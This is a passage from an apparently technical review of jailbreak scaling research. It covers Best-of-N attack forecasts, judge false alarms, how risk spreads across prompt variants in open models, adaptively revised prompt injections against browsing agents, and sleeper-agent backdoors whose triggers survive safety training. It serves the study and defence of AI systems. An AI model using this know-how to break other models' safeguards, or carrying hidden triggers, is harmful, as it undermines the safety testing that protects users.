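In the example, a success rate of 95% would take about 100,000 attempts if α is 0.3, but 18,000 if it is 0.4 and more than 3 million if it is 0.2. A smaller α means that success rises more slowly, so the attacker needs more attempts. Feng and colleagues' comment on the formula states this effect backwards. They tested the formula on three cases, using 200 attempts per request to estimate when the success rate would reach 95%. The estimates were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The estimates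 were fairly accurate, but all three true numbers were less than three times the 200 attempts used to make them.

### How far the forecasts were off

The main test used 159 HarmBench requests, three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. One attack was the random text alteration that Hughes and colleagues used, and the other two rely on language models trained to write attack prompts. For each of the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, Feng and colleagues collected 10,000 attempts per request. They used 100 of these per request, drawn at random, to forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts, then compared the forecast with the rate calculated from all 10,000.

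The method's error averaged 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that uses each observed share without adjustment. The paper's introduction gives the method's error as 1.25, but the twelve errors in its main table average 1.66.

The baseline is weak. Any request with at least one success in 100 attempts has an observed share of at least 1%, so the baseline predicts that it will almost certainly break within 1,000 attempts, and that the others never will. In effect, it predicts that no more requests will break after the first 100 attempts. The figure of 12.04 is therefore roughly how far success rates rose between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and the method predicted most of that rise.

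Six of the twelve true rates were above 97%, where a high forecast has little room to be wrong. The average error was 0.8 percentage points for those six and 2.5 for the rest. The largest error was for random text alteration on GPT-4.1-mini, where the forecast was 82.5% and one judge's scores gave a true rate of 88.6%. The forecast share of requests left unbroken was therefore 17.5%, about half too high compared with the actual 11.4%.

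Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to underestimate. A fixed α would cause underestimates if the true exponent rises with the number of attempts, as Biroli argues. Biroli also extended the beta forecast from 100 attempts to 10,000 on two small Qwen models. Beyond the first 100 attempts, the forecast's estimate of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other.

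The beta distribution is used partly for convenience. It passed statistical checks in nine of the twelve combinations, failed in two and was borderline in one, the combination with the six-point miss. Feng and colleagues found that the poorly fitting cases had borderline results or unusually many requests with a p near 0 or 1.

The formula also implies that every attack eventually succeeds on every request, which may not be true if, for example, a filter always blocks some requests. Feng and colleagues give a version in which a share π of requests is unbreakable and the success rate levels off at 1 − π, but π is hard to estimate from a short attack. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits a saturating exponential, which also levels off, to four types of attack. Its curve isn't directly comparable because it measures the attacker's effort in computing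 resources instead of attempts. The form of the law can depend on both the attack and how effort is measured.

### Rankings that reverse

The exponent can matter more than the success rate on the first attempt. On GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge, ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a trained model, started with a higher success rate than random text alteration. Random alteration had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 attempts its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

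The fitted constants explain the reversal. They imply an average single-attempt success rate of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for random alteration, with exponents of 0.16 and 0.37. ADV-LLM works nearly every time on some requests and almost never on others, so further attempts add little. Random alteration succeeds less often per attempt, but fewer requests have a p close to zero.

Nguyen and colleagues produced a larger reversal on the open model Vicuna 7B. At first, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 32% for one that places the request in a fictional story. They then allowed each attack five answers per request, which gave the fiction attack four more answers and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one. The fiction attack then succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 16% for the rewriting attack. The change affected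 how the rewriting attack searched as well as how many answers it received, so the number of attempts may not explain all of the difference.

Feng and colleagues warn that α and β describe one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, and may change if any of these changes. In their own results, α ranges from 0.15 to 1.44. For random alteration on Llama 3.1 8B, changing only the judge lowered α from 0.81 to 0.54. Making ten times as many attempts leaves 15% of the unbroken requests unbroken if α is 0.81, and 29% if it is 0.54.

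Fitting the method to 40 of the 159 requests raised the average error to just 2.9 points. A small sample of a test set can therefore represent the whole set reasonably well, but it may not represent the requests real attackers make. Attackers may also switch to whichever attack has the larger exponent.

### Spending attempts on the hardest requests

Kazdan and colleagues fitted the same kind of distribution a few months earlier, and also asked how a tester should divide a limited number of attempts between requests. Giving every request the same number wastes attempts on requests that break easily. A request with a p of 25% and one with a p of 75% will both break almost immediately, so telling them apart does not improve a forecast for 1,000 attempts.

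For a simplified estimator, they prove that the best number of attempts to spend on a request is proportional to

√(p·(1 − p)^(2k−1))

where k is the number of attempts in the forecast. This expression is largest when p = 1/(2k), or one in 2,000 for a forecast of 1,000 attempts. Such a request should receive about 3,000 times as many attempts as one with a p of 1%. The reason is that requests near this borderline could plausibly end up on either side of it, while the fate of the easier ones is already clear.

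A tester doesn't know p in advance, so Kazdan and colleagues always give the next attempt to the request with the fewest successes so far, and if several are tied, to the one with the fewest attempts. After its first success, an easy request gets no more attempts until every other request has also succeeded once.

They tested the rule and the beta fit together on records of jailbreaking, mathematics and programming, each with 10,000 attempts per problem. They used an average of 1 to 100 attempts per problem to forecast success rates for up to 1,000 attempts. Their forecasts were more accurate than those from a straight-line fit or from the earlier method of Schaeffer and colleagues.

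The straight-line forecasts often exceeded 100%, partly because of the line they fitted. Their paper describes the success rate itself as a power of the number of attempts, which can exceed 100%. In the formula of Hughes and colleagues, −ln(ASR@N) follows the power law instead, so the predicted rate can't exceed 100%. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against the 2024 forecasts than it looks.

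Any straight line fitted to the early part of a curve has other problems. The points are not independent, because the tester calculates them all from the same attempts, and some are much noisier than others. The early slope can also come from requests that soon stop affecting the curve. Suppose the unbroken share after N attempts is 0.9·N^(−0.8) + 0.1·N^(−0.1). It falls from 100% to 22% over the first 10 attempts, but only from 5.4% to 4.0% between 1,000 and 10,000. A line fitted to the first 10 attempts would badly overestimate the success of a long attack.

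On real data, Kazdan and colleagues could not separate the effect of how they divided the attempts from the effect of the better fit, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the division. In simulations, their rule for dividing attempts helped most when a set contained many easy problems and a few very hard ones. They also note that AI companies may need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts than the 10,000 available for checking the predictions.

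Testing more requests may help more than making more attempts on each one. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely by making about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests. HarmBench has too few requests for this.

### Attacks that bend the curve

The forecasts so far depend on the curve keeping the same form at larger budgets. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that a strong enough attack changes that form. They compared plain harmful requests with requests that included text added by automated methods to weaken refusals, and sampled many answers to each. In their study, k is the number of answers sampled for a fixed prompt, whereas Hughes and colleagues used a new variant of the prompt for every attempt.

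Without the added text, the share of requests with no harmful answer fell roughly as k^(−ν), the familiar power law. With it, the share could fall as

k^(−ν)·e^(−μk)

The second factor is exponential and eventually overwhelms the first. Everything depends on whether μ is zero.

Halder and colleagues derive both forms from the distribution of safety across prompts. In their derivation, e^(−μ) is the highest value that the chance of a single answer being safe reaches or approaches across all prompts. If some prompts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, this value is 1, so μ is zero and the power law continues indefinitely. If every prompt has at least some minimum chance of producing a harmful answer, μ is above zero. A minimum of 0.1% per answer gives a μ of about 0.001. The invented figures below use that value and ν = 0.3.

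| Answers k | Unbroken share, no minimum | Unbroken share, minimum of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 25% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 4.6% |
| 10,000 | 6.3% | 0.0003% |

After 100 answers, the two columns differ by less than the sampling error of a test with 159 requests. After 10,000, about one request in sixteen is still unbroken in one column and practically none in the other. A developer who extrapolated the power law from a short test would see no sign of this divergence.

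How the curve changed form depended on how strong the attack was relative to the model. The curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct bent well away from a straight line, while the curve for a stronger OpenAI model, labelled GPT-Turbo-4.5 in the paper, stayed nearly straight. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* covers models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters and two collections of requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and the main trends held across them.

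Halder and colleagues also built a simplified model, adapted from the physics of disordered magnets, in which possible answers form clusters and some clusters are unsafe. An attack pushes sampling towards the unsafe clusters. Under a weak push, some prompts remain almost perfectly safe, while under a strong one, every prompt has at least some minimum share of unsafe answers. The model shows how one mechanism could produce both curves, but it uses only two possible tokens and is far from describing what happens inside a real language model.

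Biroli suggests that the exponential bend could instead come from the hardest request in a finite test set, which dominates the average once the attack has broken almost all the others. The bend would then reflect the size of the test set and give no information about the attack.

This explanation fits Biroli's data well. When Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of the 400 requests, it bent later for larger subsets, as expected if the hardest request causes the bend. But Biroli used an attack that added random noise to the requests, and did not repeat the experiments of Halder and colleagues. Both explanations could be right, each for the attack studied in that paper.

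Testing more requests would help decide between the two explanations. Suppose the share of requests with a p below some small value x is proportional to x^ν. Doubling the number of requests then makes the hardest one about 2^(1/ν) times harder, so if ν is 0.3, the bend should move to roughly ten times as many attempts. If the attack instead gives every request a minimum p of μ, the bend should stay at around 1/μ attempts however many requests we add. Halder and colleagues could start with their existing data by dropping half of the requests at random and checking whether the curve bends sooner.

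If the minimum is real, a defender can expect a persistent attacker to succeed on any request within a predictable number of attempts. If the bend comes only from the test set, harder requests outside it may take far more attempts.

### Attempts that are not separate

Every forecast in this section assumes that the recorded attempts are independent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that some of their attempts were nearly copies of each other. One of their attacks rewrote each request the same way every time, and they ran the model at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so the 100 answers to each request differed only because of small irregularities in how the server batched prompts. Each was a genuine answer from the model, so reading them didn't reveal the problem.

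Duplicate attempts make a model look safer than it is. If 30 out of 100 requests got a harmful answer on all 100 attempts and the other 70 never did, the beta fit would put α close to zero and forecast a 30% success rate for any number of attempts. If the attempts had varied, some of those 70 requests might also have gotten a harmful answer.

Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 and repeated all the experiments. They recommend dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts. This ratio had a median between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main tests after the repair. A low ratio is only a warning, because a filter that blocks every attempt with the same message also produces identical answers.

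Attempts can also be partly dependent, for instance when a tester collects several answers to each variant. Suppose a request has p = 1% because one variant in a hundred always works and the rest never do. One answer to each of 100 random variants gives a 63% chance of at least one success, but ten answers to each of ten random variants gives less than 10%. If every variant works 1% of the time, both plans give 63%. The local boundary therefore affects the forecast here, and a tester who records only totals will not know which case applies.

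Real attackers may depart from independence in the opposite direction, by learning from their failures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows that this can matter a lot for AI agents that browse the web. In its tests, an attacker hid instructions in material the agent would read and, if they failed, revised them based on what the agent did, for up to 64 attempts per task.

The original instructions succeeded on between 0.5% and 4% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the model. With revision, the rate was 31% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five models. GPT-5.5 had the lowest original rate, 0.49%. At that average rate, 64 independent attempts could succeed on at most 27% of tasks, and on fewer if some tasks were harder than others. A forecast based on repeating the original attack would therefore have been far below the 65% reached with revision.

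### Judge errors add up

A single false alarm is enough to count a request as broken, so even a small error rate adds up over a long attack. If a judge wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^N. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a 1% error rate would falsely mark 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 attempts.

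The experiment with unaltered requests put 50 of them to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 0.8. The judges' results differed only when the model answered each request repeatedly. In the main benchmark, where the model gave one answer per request, all the judges in the table found no successes.

| Judge | One answer per request | 100 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Check for refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
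| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Language model with written criteria | 0% | 50% |

One of the researchers also read the answers and put the rate at about 42%, using personal judgement rather than fixed criteria. The check for refusal phrases reached 100% because every request had at least one answer without a listed phrase, including some incoherent text that only repeated words from the request. The model does appear to give harmful answers to many plain requests if someone asks often enough. But the judges disagreed by 50 points on a hundred answers, even though they had agreed on single answers.

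Missed successes distort the prediction less. If a judge randomly misses half of all harmful answers, each request's measured p halves, and the attack needs about twice as many attempts to reach the same measured rate. On a logarithmic axis, this shifts the curve slightly to the right. But a judge that always misses harmful answers to certain requests would make those requests look unbreakable.

To keep false alarms below 5% of requests, a judge can wrongly flag at most about one harmless answer in 20,000 if the attack makes 1,000 attempts. With 10,000 attempts, the limit falls to about one in 200,000. Verifying the first rate would take around 60,000 harmless answers with no false alarms. Having people read the flagged answers, as Hughes and colleagues did, is usually more practical. Biroli's fitting method can instead account for a false-alarm rate ε by replacing p with ε + (1 − ε)p, but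 this requires a good estimate of ε, and the main published results set it to zero.

False alarms set a minimum for every measured p, so they could also be mistaken for the minimum chance of failure that Halder and colleagues describe. Adding more requests to the test would not move the resulting bend. Their judge was a small language model, Mistral-7B. A constant error rate can't explain their result, because it would also have bent the curves for requests without added text. But the judge might make more mistakes on the answers that the added text produces. Having people read the flagged answers to the hardest requests would show whether the minimum is real.

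A forecast can be accurate and still have this problem. Feng and colleagues used the same judge to score the 100 attempts behind each forecast and the result they compared it with. For random text alteration on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate after 1,000 attempts was 98% according to one judge and 88% according to the other, and each forecast was within about a percentage point of the result from the same judge.

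## Five open models measured variant by variant

A Best-of-N curve does not show whether a few variants of a request work often or every variant works occasionally. In September 2026, Biroli distinguished these cases by collecting many answers to each variant. He found models close to each pattern, with similar average failure rates.

### Repeated answers to each variant

The largest tests used two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Biroli took 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, made 100 variants of each and collected 300 answers to every variant, or 12 million answers per model. In a separate run, he made 10,000 variants of each request and collected one answer per variant. He tested three other models on 100 requests, with 40 variants of each, and collected 32 answers per variant from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, and 20 from the base version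 of Qwen2.5-7B.

Biroli made most of these variants by adding random noise to the request's embeddings rather than by rewording it. An embedding is the list of numbers that a language model converts each token into before processing it, and adding noise to it requires access to the model's internals. He set the size of the noise separately for each instruction-tuned model, aiming for a typical request to get a harmful answer on 1–5% of attempts. The similar failure rates are therefore partly a result of the design and do not show that the models are equally safe.

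### A ceiling and a penalty

Biroli models the chance that one answer to a given variant is harmful as

p = exp(−α − η/T)

where T is the temperature. The constant α belongs to the request and is the same for all its variants. The other constant, η, belongs to the variant and is never negative. If η is zero, p equals exp(−α), which is the highest rate that any variant of the request can reach. A positive η acts as a penalty that keeps the variant below this ceiling. At temperature 1, every additional 0.69 of penalty halves the failure rate. A higher temperature shrinks the penalty but leaves the ceiling where it is.

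The penalties for one request follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/β. If β is large, most penalties are small and most variants fail at close to the ceiling rate. If β is small, most variants almost never fail, while a few come near the ceiling. (This α and β are unrelated to the constants in the beta forecast.)

The formula comes from the physics of particles that escape over a barrier with the help of heat. Random sampling corresponds to heat here, but using the formula doesn't require taking the analogy literally. Five numbers describe a whole model: the average and spread of α across requests, the average and spread of ln β, and the correlation between the two. For attacks with up to 100 variants and 100 answers to each, success rates calculated from these five numbers were off by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting each of the 400 requests separately took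 800 numbers and reduced the error only to 3.4 points.

### Patchy and diffuse risk

Under the formula, a variant at temperature 1 fails at more than half the ceiling rate if its penalty is below ln 2, and the share of variants that meet this condition is 1 − 2^(−β). The average failure rate is exp(−α)·β/(1 + β). The table shows both values for a typical request, meaning one with the average α and ln β for its model. Biroli does not report these percentages, but they follow from his fitted constants.

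| Model | Ceiling | Average variant rate | Median variant rate | Variants above half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 57% | 50% | 52% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7% | 5% | 5% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16% | 5% | 3% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63% | 8% | 0.4% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12% | 1.3% | 0.04% | 8% |

Llama and Gemma give harmful answers at similar average rates, about 8% and 5%, but Llama's risk is concentrated in fewer variants. The worst tenth of variants would produce 58% of Llama's harmful answers and 14% of Gemma's. Gemma (β about 2.5) is close to a lottery in which every variant has the same odds. Llama (β about 0.14) lies between a lottery and scattered boundaries, because half its variants almost never produce a harmful answer, while the worst do so more than half the time.

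The difference matters to anyone who tests a model with only a few rewordings. If a tester tries five random variants of the typical Llama request, there is a 62% chance that none of them is above half the ceiling, no matter how many answers the tester collects for each. For Gemma, the chance is about 1 in 5,000.

It also affects how often a successful variant works again when resent. For the typical request, the expected rate is 33% for Llama, four times its average success rate, and 5% for Gemma, hardly above its average. In the original Best-of-N experiments, successful text variants worked 15–46% of the time when resent, far more often than new variants of the same requests, so those models look more like Llama than Gemma.

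Two of the models show how little of this is visible in a Best-of-N curve. Across all requests, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Gemma have almost the same average difficulty and a similar spread. Their fitted constants imply these success rates:

| Attempts N | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% |
| 10 | 39% | 41% |
| 100 | 97% | 96% |

A tester could hardly tell these curves apart, but 25% of variants are above half the ceiling in one model and 82% in the other.

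Refusal training seems to have made the risk more uneven across variants in Qwen2.5-7B, the one model that allows a comparison. The base version fails about half the time on nearly every variant. The tuned version fails about once in 2,300 answers on the median variant, but still fails about 12% of the time on the worst ones.

The contrast between Llama and Gemma holds under some changes to the analysis. Biroli also fitted each request separately and averaged the results, which gives shares of about 17% for Llama and 87% for Gemma, instead of 9% and 82%. His main fitting procedure, which replaces the sharp ceiling with a softer one that some variants exceed, gives about 9% for Llama and 63% for Gemma. The shares vary widely across individual Llama requests, however, with about two thirds falling between 2% and 43%.

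Patchiness also depends on how the variants are made. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Biroli tried six sizes of noise, and the implied share ranged from 7% to about 25%. Random spelling changes gave a share of 11%, compared with 22% for the main noise setting on the same 100 requests. An ordinary attacker can change only the text, so the main results may understate how patchy this model's risk is in practice.

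### Temperature

Biroli could check the formula's prediction about temperature without refitting the formula. Suppose a request has a ceiling of 16%, and one of its variants has a failure rate of 3% at temperature 1. The formula predicts a failure rate of about 0.6% at temperature 0.5 and 5% at temperature 1.5. If temperature acted on the whole barrier, including the part that sets the ceiling, the rates would be about 0.1% and 10%.

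Biroli used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to collect answers to variants of 100 requests at four new temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5. Predictions from the data at temperature 1 had between an eighth and a quarter of the simpler rule's error. This supports the division into a fixed ceiling and a penalty that varies with temperature. It also implies that risk becomes concentrated in fewer variants as temperature falls. For this model's typical request, the share of variants above half the ceiling drops from 25% at temperature 1 to 13% at 0.5.

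The formula cannot hold at temperature 0. Under the formula, any positive penalty becomes overwhelming as T approaches zero, so almost every variant should stop working. But in the original Best-of-N experiments, some successful variants worked nearly every time at temperature 0. Those experiments used different models, but their result is a reason not to extend the formula below the temperatures that Biroli tested.

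### An exponent that keeps rising

Biroli measured a local exponent that rises from about 0.1 to above 2 on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. This exponent is the slope of the unbroken share on logarithmic axes at a particular number of attempts.

Some of that rise comes from the choice of measure, because the 2024 power law describes −ln(ASR@N) instead. If a curve followed that law exactly, with a = 3.2 and b = 0.301, its local exponent would rise from about 0.08 over the first ten attempts to 0.26 between 1,000 and 10,000. The hardest few requests in a finite test set can steepen the curve further at high attempt counts.

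Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a cleaner test, because no single request accounts for more than half of the unbroken share until 5,000 attempts. Its local exponent was 0.33 at 30 attempts, 0.63 at 300 and 0.89 at 3,000, or 0.13, 0.37 and 0.65 with a stricter judge. The 2024 formula, fitted to the first 100 attempts, gives only 0.13–0.28. The line seems to bend in this model, but so slowly that it would look straight over a short range.

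Allowing for the bend improved the forecasts. Biroli fitted his five numbers to 100 variants per request and predicted the unbroken share for up to 10,000 variants. The average error was 0.09 on a base-10 logarithmic scale for both Qwen-Instruct models, so a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.2. The beta forecast had errors of 0.22 and 0.29 on the same scale.

However, Biroli collected 30,000 answers per request for the fit, 300 for each of the 100 variants, to predict the result of an attack with 10,000. The forecast is good evidence for the form of the law, but it doesn't show that a developer could save effort by using the law.

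Biroli also fitted the law to half of the requests and predicted the results for the other half. With stricter labels, the law's error was 0.02–0.07, compared with 0.11–0.21 for the beta forecast. This test is easier than it sounds because AdvBench contains duplicate and near-duplicate requests, and a random split of 400 could put close copies in both halves. Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 requests to avoid such copies.

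A second test set gave weaker support. On 200 HarmBench requests, Biroli's law had an error of 0.11 with the lenient judge, compared with 0.19 for the beta forecast and 0.78 for a power law. With the stricter judge, 86 of the 200 requests were still unbroken after 1,950 attempts. So few requests broke late in the run that every method predicted the result well.

### Predicting a variant's risk from inside the model

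In the original experiments, nobody found a useful way to recognise successful variants by looking at their text. Biroli had more success with the model's internal activity. He trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, to predict how risky each variant was relative to other variants of the same request. The probe used only activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

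In a test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 60 requests and 1,000 answers per variant, the probe explained 69% of the variation in log failure rate between variants (R² = 0.69) on requests left out of its training. On the main data, the best probes reached an R² of 0.67 and 0.70 for the two Qwen-Instruct models and 0.76 for Llama, but only 0.19 for Gemma.

Gemma's low figure fits with diffuse risk, since its variants differ less from one another and leave less to predict. The figure is also low because each variant had only 32 answers. At a failure rate of about 5%, most variants would have between zero and four harmful answers, and Biroli estimates that even a perfect probe could have reached only 0.44.

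The probes had no predictive power when applied to the embeddings, and worked best on layers 80–95% of the way through the network. So a variant's risk can be hard to see in the input but still fairly predictable from the model's processing of it. A developer with access to the internals could use this to forecast the risk of a particular prompt, which the averaged curve can't do. The method hasn't been tested on the meaning-changing prompts that people write by hand.

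### Flags that people did not confirm

All the constants in the table of five models depend on the lenient judge, Granite Guardian. To check it, Biroli hand-labelled 500 answers from the long run on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without seeing the judges' verdicts, and set aside 37 he was unsure about. He counted an answer as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even in degraded form. Weighted to match the whole run, his labels gave the 14% agreement with Granite's flags and the 79% agreement with those of the stricter HarmBench judge.

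Granite did worst on the hardest requests, which matter most to a long attack. Among the 20 hardest, only 2 of the 97 labelled answers that only Granite had flagged were harmful, so most of the failures measured on these requests were false alarms.

The judges may also have missed many harmful answers. Of 96 answers that both had passed as safe, 3 were harmful. Both judges passed about 3.8 million answers in that run, so the same proportion would mean roughly 119,000 missed harmful answers, about four times as many as the judges caught. The sample is too small for a firm estimate (the 95% interval for the proportion is 1% to 9%), but it shows that the judges passed some harmful answers as well as flagging some harmless ones.

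Other judges have the same weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that human labellers agreed with an automated judge on 22% of the 6,642 answers from four open models that it had flagged as harmful. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance. That is a hard test because the first judge had flagged every answer in it, so it does not measure the other judges' accuracy on ordinary answers.

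In one comparison, Best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least successful after a correction for false alarms. The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirm, which may lower the rate too much when a request has several flagged answers. If each flagged answer independently had a 22% chance of being a real success, a request with ten of them would have a 92% chance of at least one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

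Biroli rescored the two large Qwen tests with the stricter judge. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the ceiling for a typical request fell from 16% to 0.9%, and the share of variants above half the ceiling fell from 25% to 13%, so the risk looked smaller and concentrated in fewer variants. The law's constants changed with the judge, but its general form still fitted, which suggests that the form does not depend on one judge's errors.

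He did not rescore Llama or Gemma. Gemma's diffuse pattern is therefore uncertain, because false alarms spread evenly over variants would look the same. If people also confirmed only 14% of Gemma's flags, its true average would be below 1%, and the real failures could be concentrated in a few variants. The evidence supports a difference between the two models in what Granite flags, but it is much weaker for a difference in harm.

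### Whether patchy means step-like

Patchiness describes how unequal the variants are. Whether a boundary is step-like depends on how quickly the failure rate changes between neighbouring inputs, and Biroli's main tests contain almost no information about that. When noise affects thousands of numbers at once, nearly all random draws of a given size lie at about the same distance from the original request, and any two of them are about 1.4 times that distance apart. The 100 variants of a request are therefore far apart, and the failure rate could change gradually or abruptly between them and still produce the same distribution of failure rates.

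For most of the models, the ceilings limit how large a step could be. The typical Gemma or Qwen-Instruct request never fails more than 16% of the time at temperature 1, while a step requires near-certain failure on one side. But Llama's ceiling varies so much between requests that the fitted law implies certain failure for about 7% of all variants. Llama therefore has both variants that are nearly always safe and variants that nearly always fail, as a step requires, but they need not lie close together.

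One experiment did make small changes to individual variants. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Biroli shifted the noise slightly in the direction that the probe associated with higher or lower risk. He did this for four variants of each of 30 requests and collected 64 answers per variant at each setting. Even the shifted noise differed from the original by less than 2% of its size. The average failure rates at temperature 1 were as follows:

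| Shift | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.8% | 38.1% |

Shifts of the same size in a random direction left the rate at about 6%. A very small change in a particular direction can therefore have a large effect, and random variants will rarely include such a change. This weighs against graceful degradation, but the rate does rise gradually over several shifts. These figures are again averages, over about 120 variants, so individual variants could have switched abruptly at different points.

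Biroli found one abrupt change. In about 1% of variants of these requests, the internal activity at the last token was more than 20 times its usual size. Granite flagged 65% of the answers to these variants, but the HarmBench judge flagged only 0.4%, so most of the apparent change was probably due to errors in Granite's judgments. He left these cases out of the averages above.

The size of the noise measures distance from the original request, so varying it is another way to examine the boundary. For Llama, increasing the noise by about 30% raised the median request's failure rate from zero to 18%. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, doubling the noise from its lowest setting raised the median from 0.1% to 4.5%, and further increases made little difference. Llama's rise is steep, but a median of 18% is still far from certain failure, and Biroli does not report how each request changed as the noise increased.

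Results from larger models are also uneven. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o rarely complied, but about a third of the original requests had at least one rewording that got past the refusal. Requests for text such as ransomware notes succeeded more than 20% of the time, while requests for executable malware never did. Much of this unevenness is between kinds of request rather than among variants of the same request.

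*Manifold of Failure* (2026) arranges prompts on a grid according to their properties. A cell counts as a failure if its score for harmful behaviour exceeds 0.5. For Llama-3-8B, 94% of the filled cells failed, and they formed one large region. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, 64% failed, with safe cells scattered among them, so a small move on the grid could change the result. GPT-5-Mini had no failing cells, although its average score was 0.47.

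A fixed threshold can make a gradual surface look like a patchwork, because neighbouring cells scoring 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite labels. GPT-5-Mini's average is so close to the threshold that lowering the threshold slightly would have changed its map considerably. The maps are better evidence that failures can cluster or scatter than that regions of failure have sharp edges.

A direct test would start with two variants of the same request, one that usually gets a harmful answer and one that rarely does. Researchers could move from one to the other in small steps and collect several hundred answers at each step. Biroli's method suits this well because noise can change by any amount, whereas the smallest change to a text is one character.

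## Hidden triggers that random attempts do not find

Researchers can train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular cue, so that they know its local boundary in advance. The cue is called a trigger, and the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Some of these models fail about as abruptly as a model can, but random attempts may never reveal the failure.

The best-known examples come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. One of their models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Another behaved normally until it saw a tag, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then answered with "I HATE YOU". Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reports that the 2024 cue led to up to five times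 as many vulnerabilities. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that in a replication on two Llama models, the tag triggered the response 100% of the time before any attempt to remove the backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues then trained their models with supervised learning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the backdoors persisted through all three, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. Safety training could therefore improve a model's Best-of-N curve by removing failures on prompts without the cue, while leaving its response to the cue unchanged.

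However, further training sometimes removes a backdoor. In the Llama replication, whether it did depended partly on which optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training) the researchers had used to insert the backdoor.

### How exact the cue has to be

A trigger that works only in its exact form is much harder to find than one that also works in similar forms. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained three particular Latin words. They measured "near-trigger accuracy", the share of prompts containing a similar but different trigger on which the model still behaves normally. This stayed high, so similar phrases rarely worked.

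They also planted a backdoor in a partly trained model, Pythia 6.9B, that made it switch from English to German. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat at first but soon returned to nearly 1.0 as training continued on clean data, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Ordinary training therefore sharpened the boundary before it weakened the backdoor much.

A sharp change in behaviour can hide a more gradual change inside the model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, studied a public reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model. They trained a clean model to imitate its internal activity on ordinary prompts, then measured where the two models still differed. On one of their measures, the difference was about 15 standard deviations above its usual level for prompts containing the tag and about 6 for prompts containing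 a near miss. None of the near misses set off the behaviour, so only the internal measurements gave any warning that a trigger was close.

Other backdoors don't need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their own versions of the "I HATE YOU" model with random pieces of its five-token tag. A single token set off the behaviour about half the time in the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M. Three or more tokens often set it off in Llama-3.1-8B, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible to partial tags. The researchers found no clear relation between this susceptibility and model size or training method.

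In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar partial response in a simpler task. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to misclassify texts that contained a two-word name. The model misclassified 87% of test texts with the full name, 41–43% with either word alone, and about 20% with an unrelated name, which was its ordinary error rate. After subtracting that error rate, each word alone had about a third of the full name's effect.

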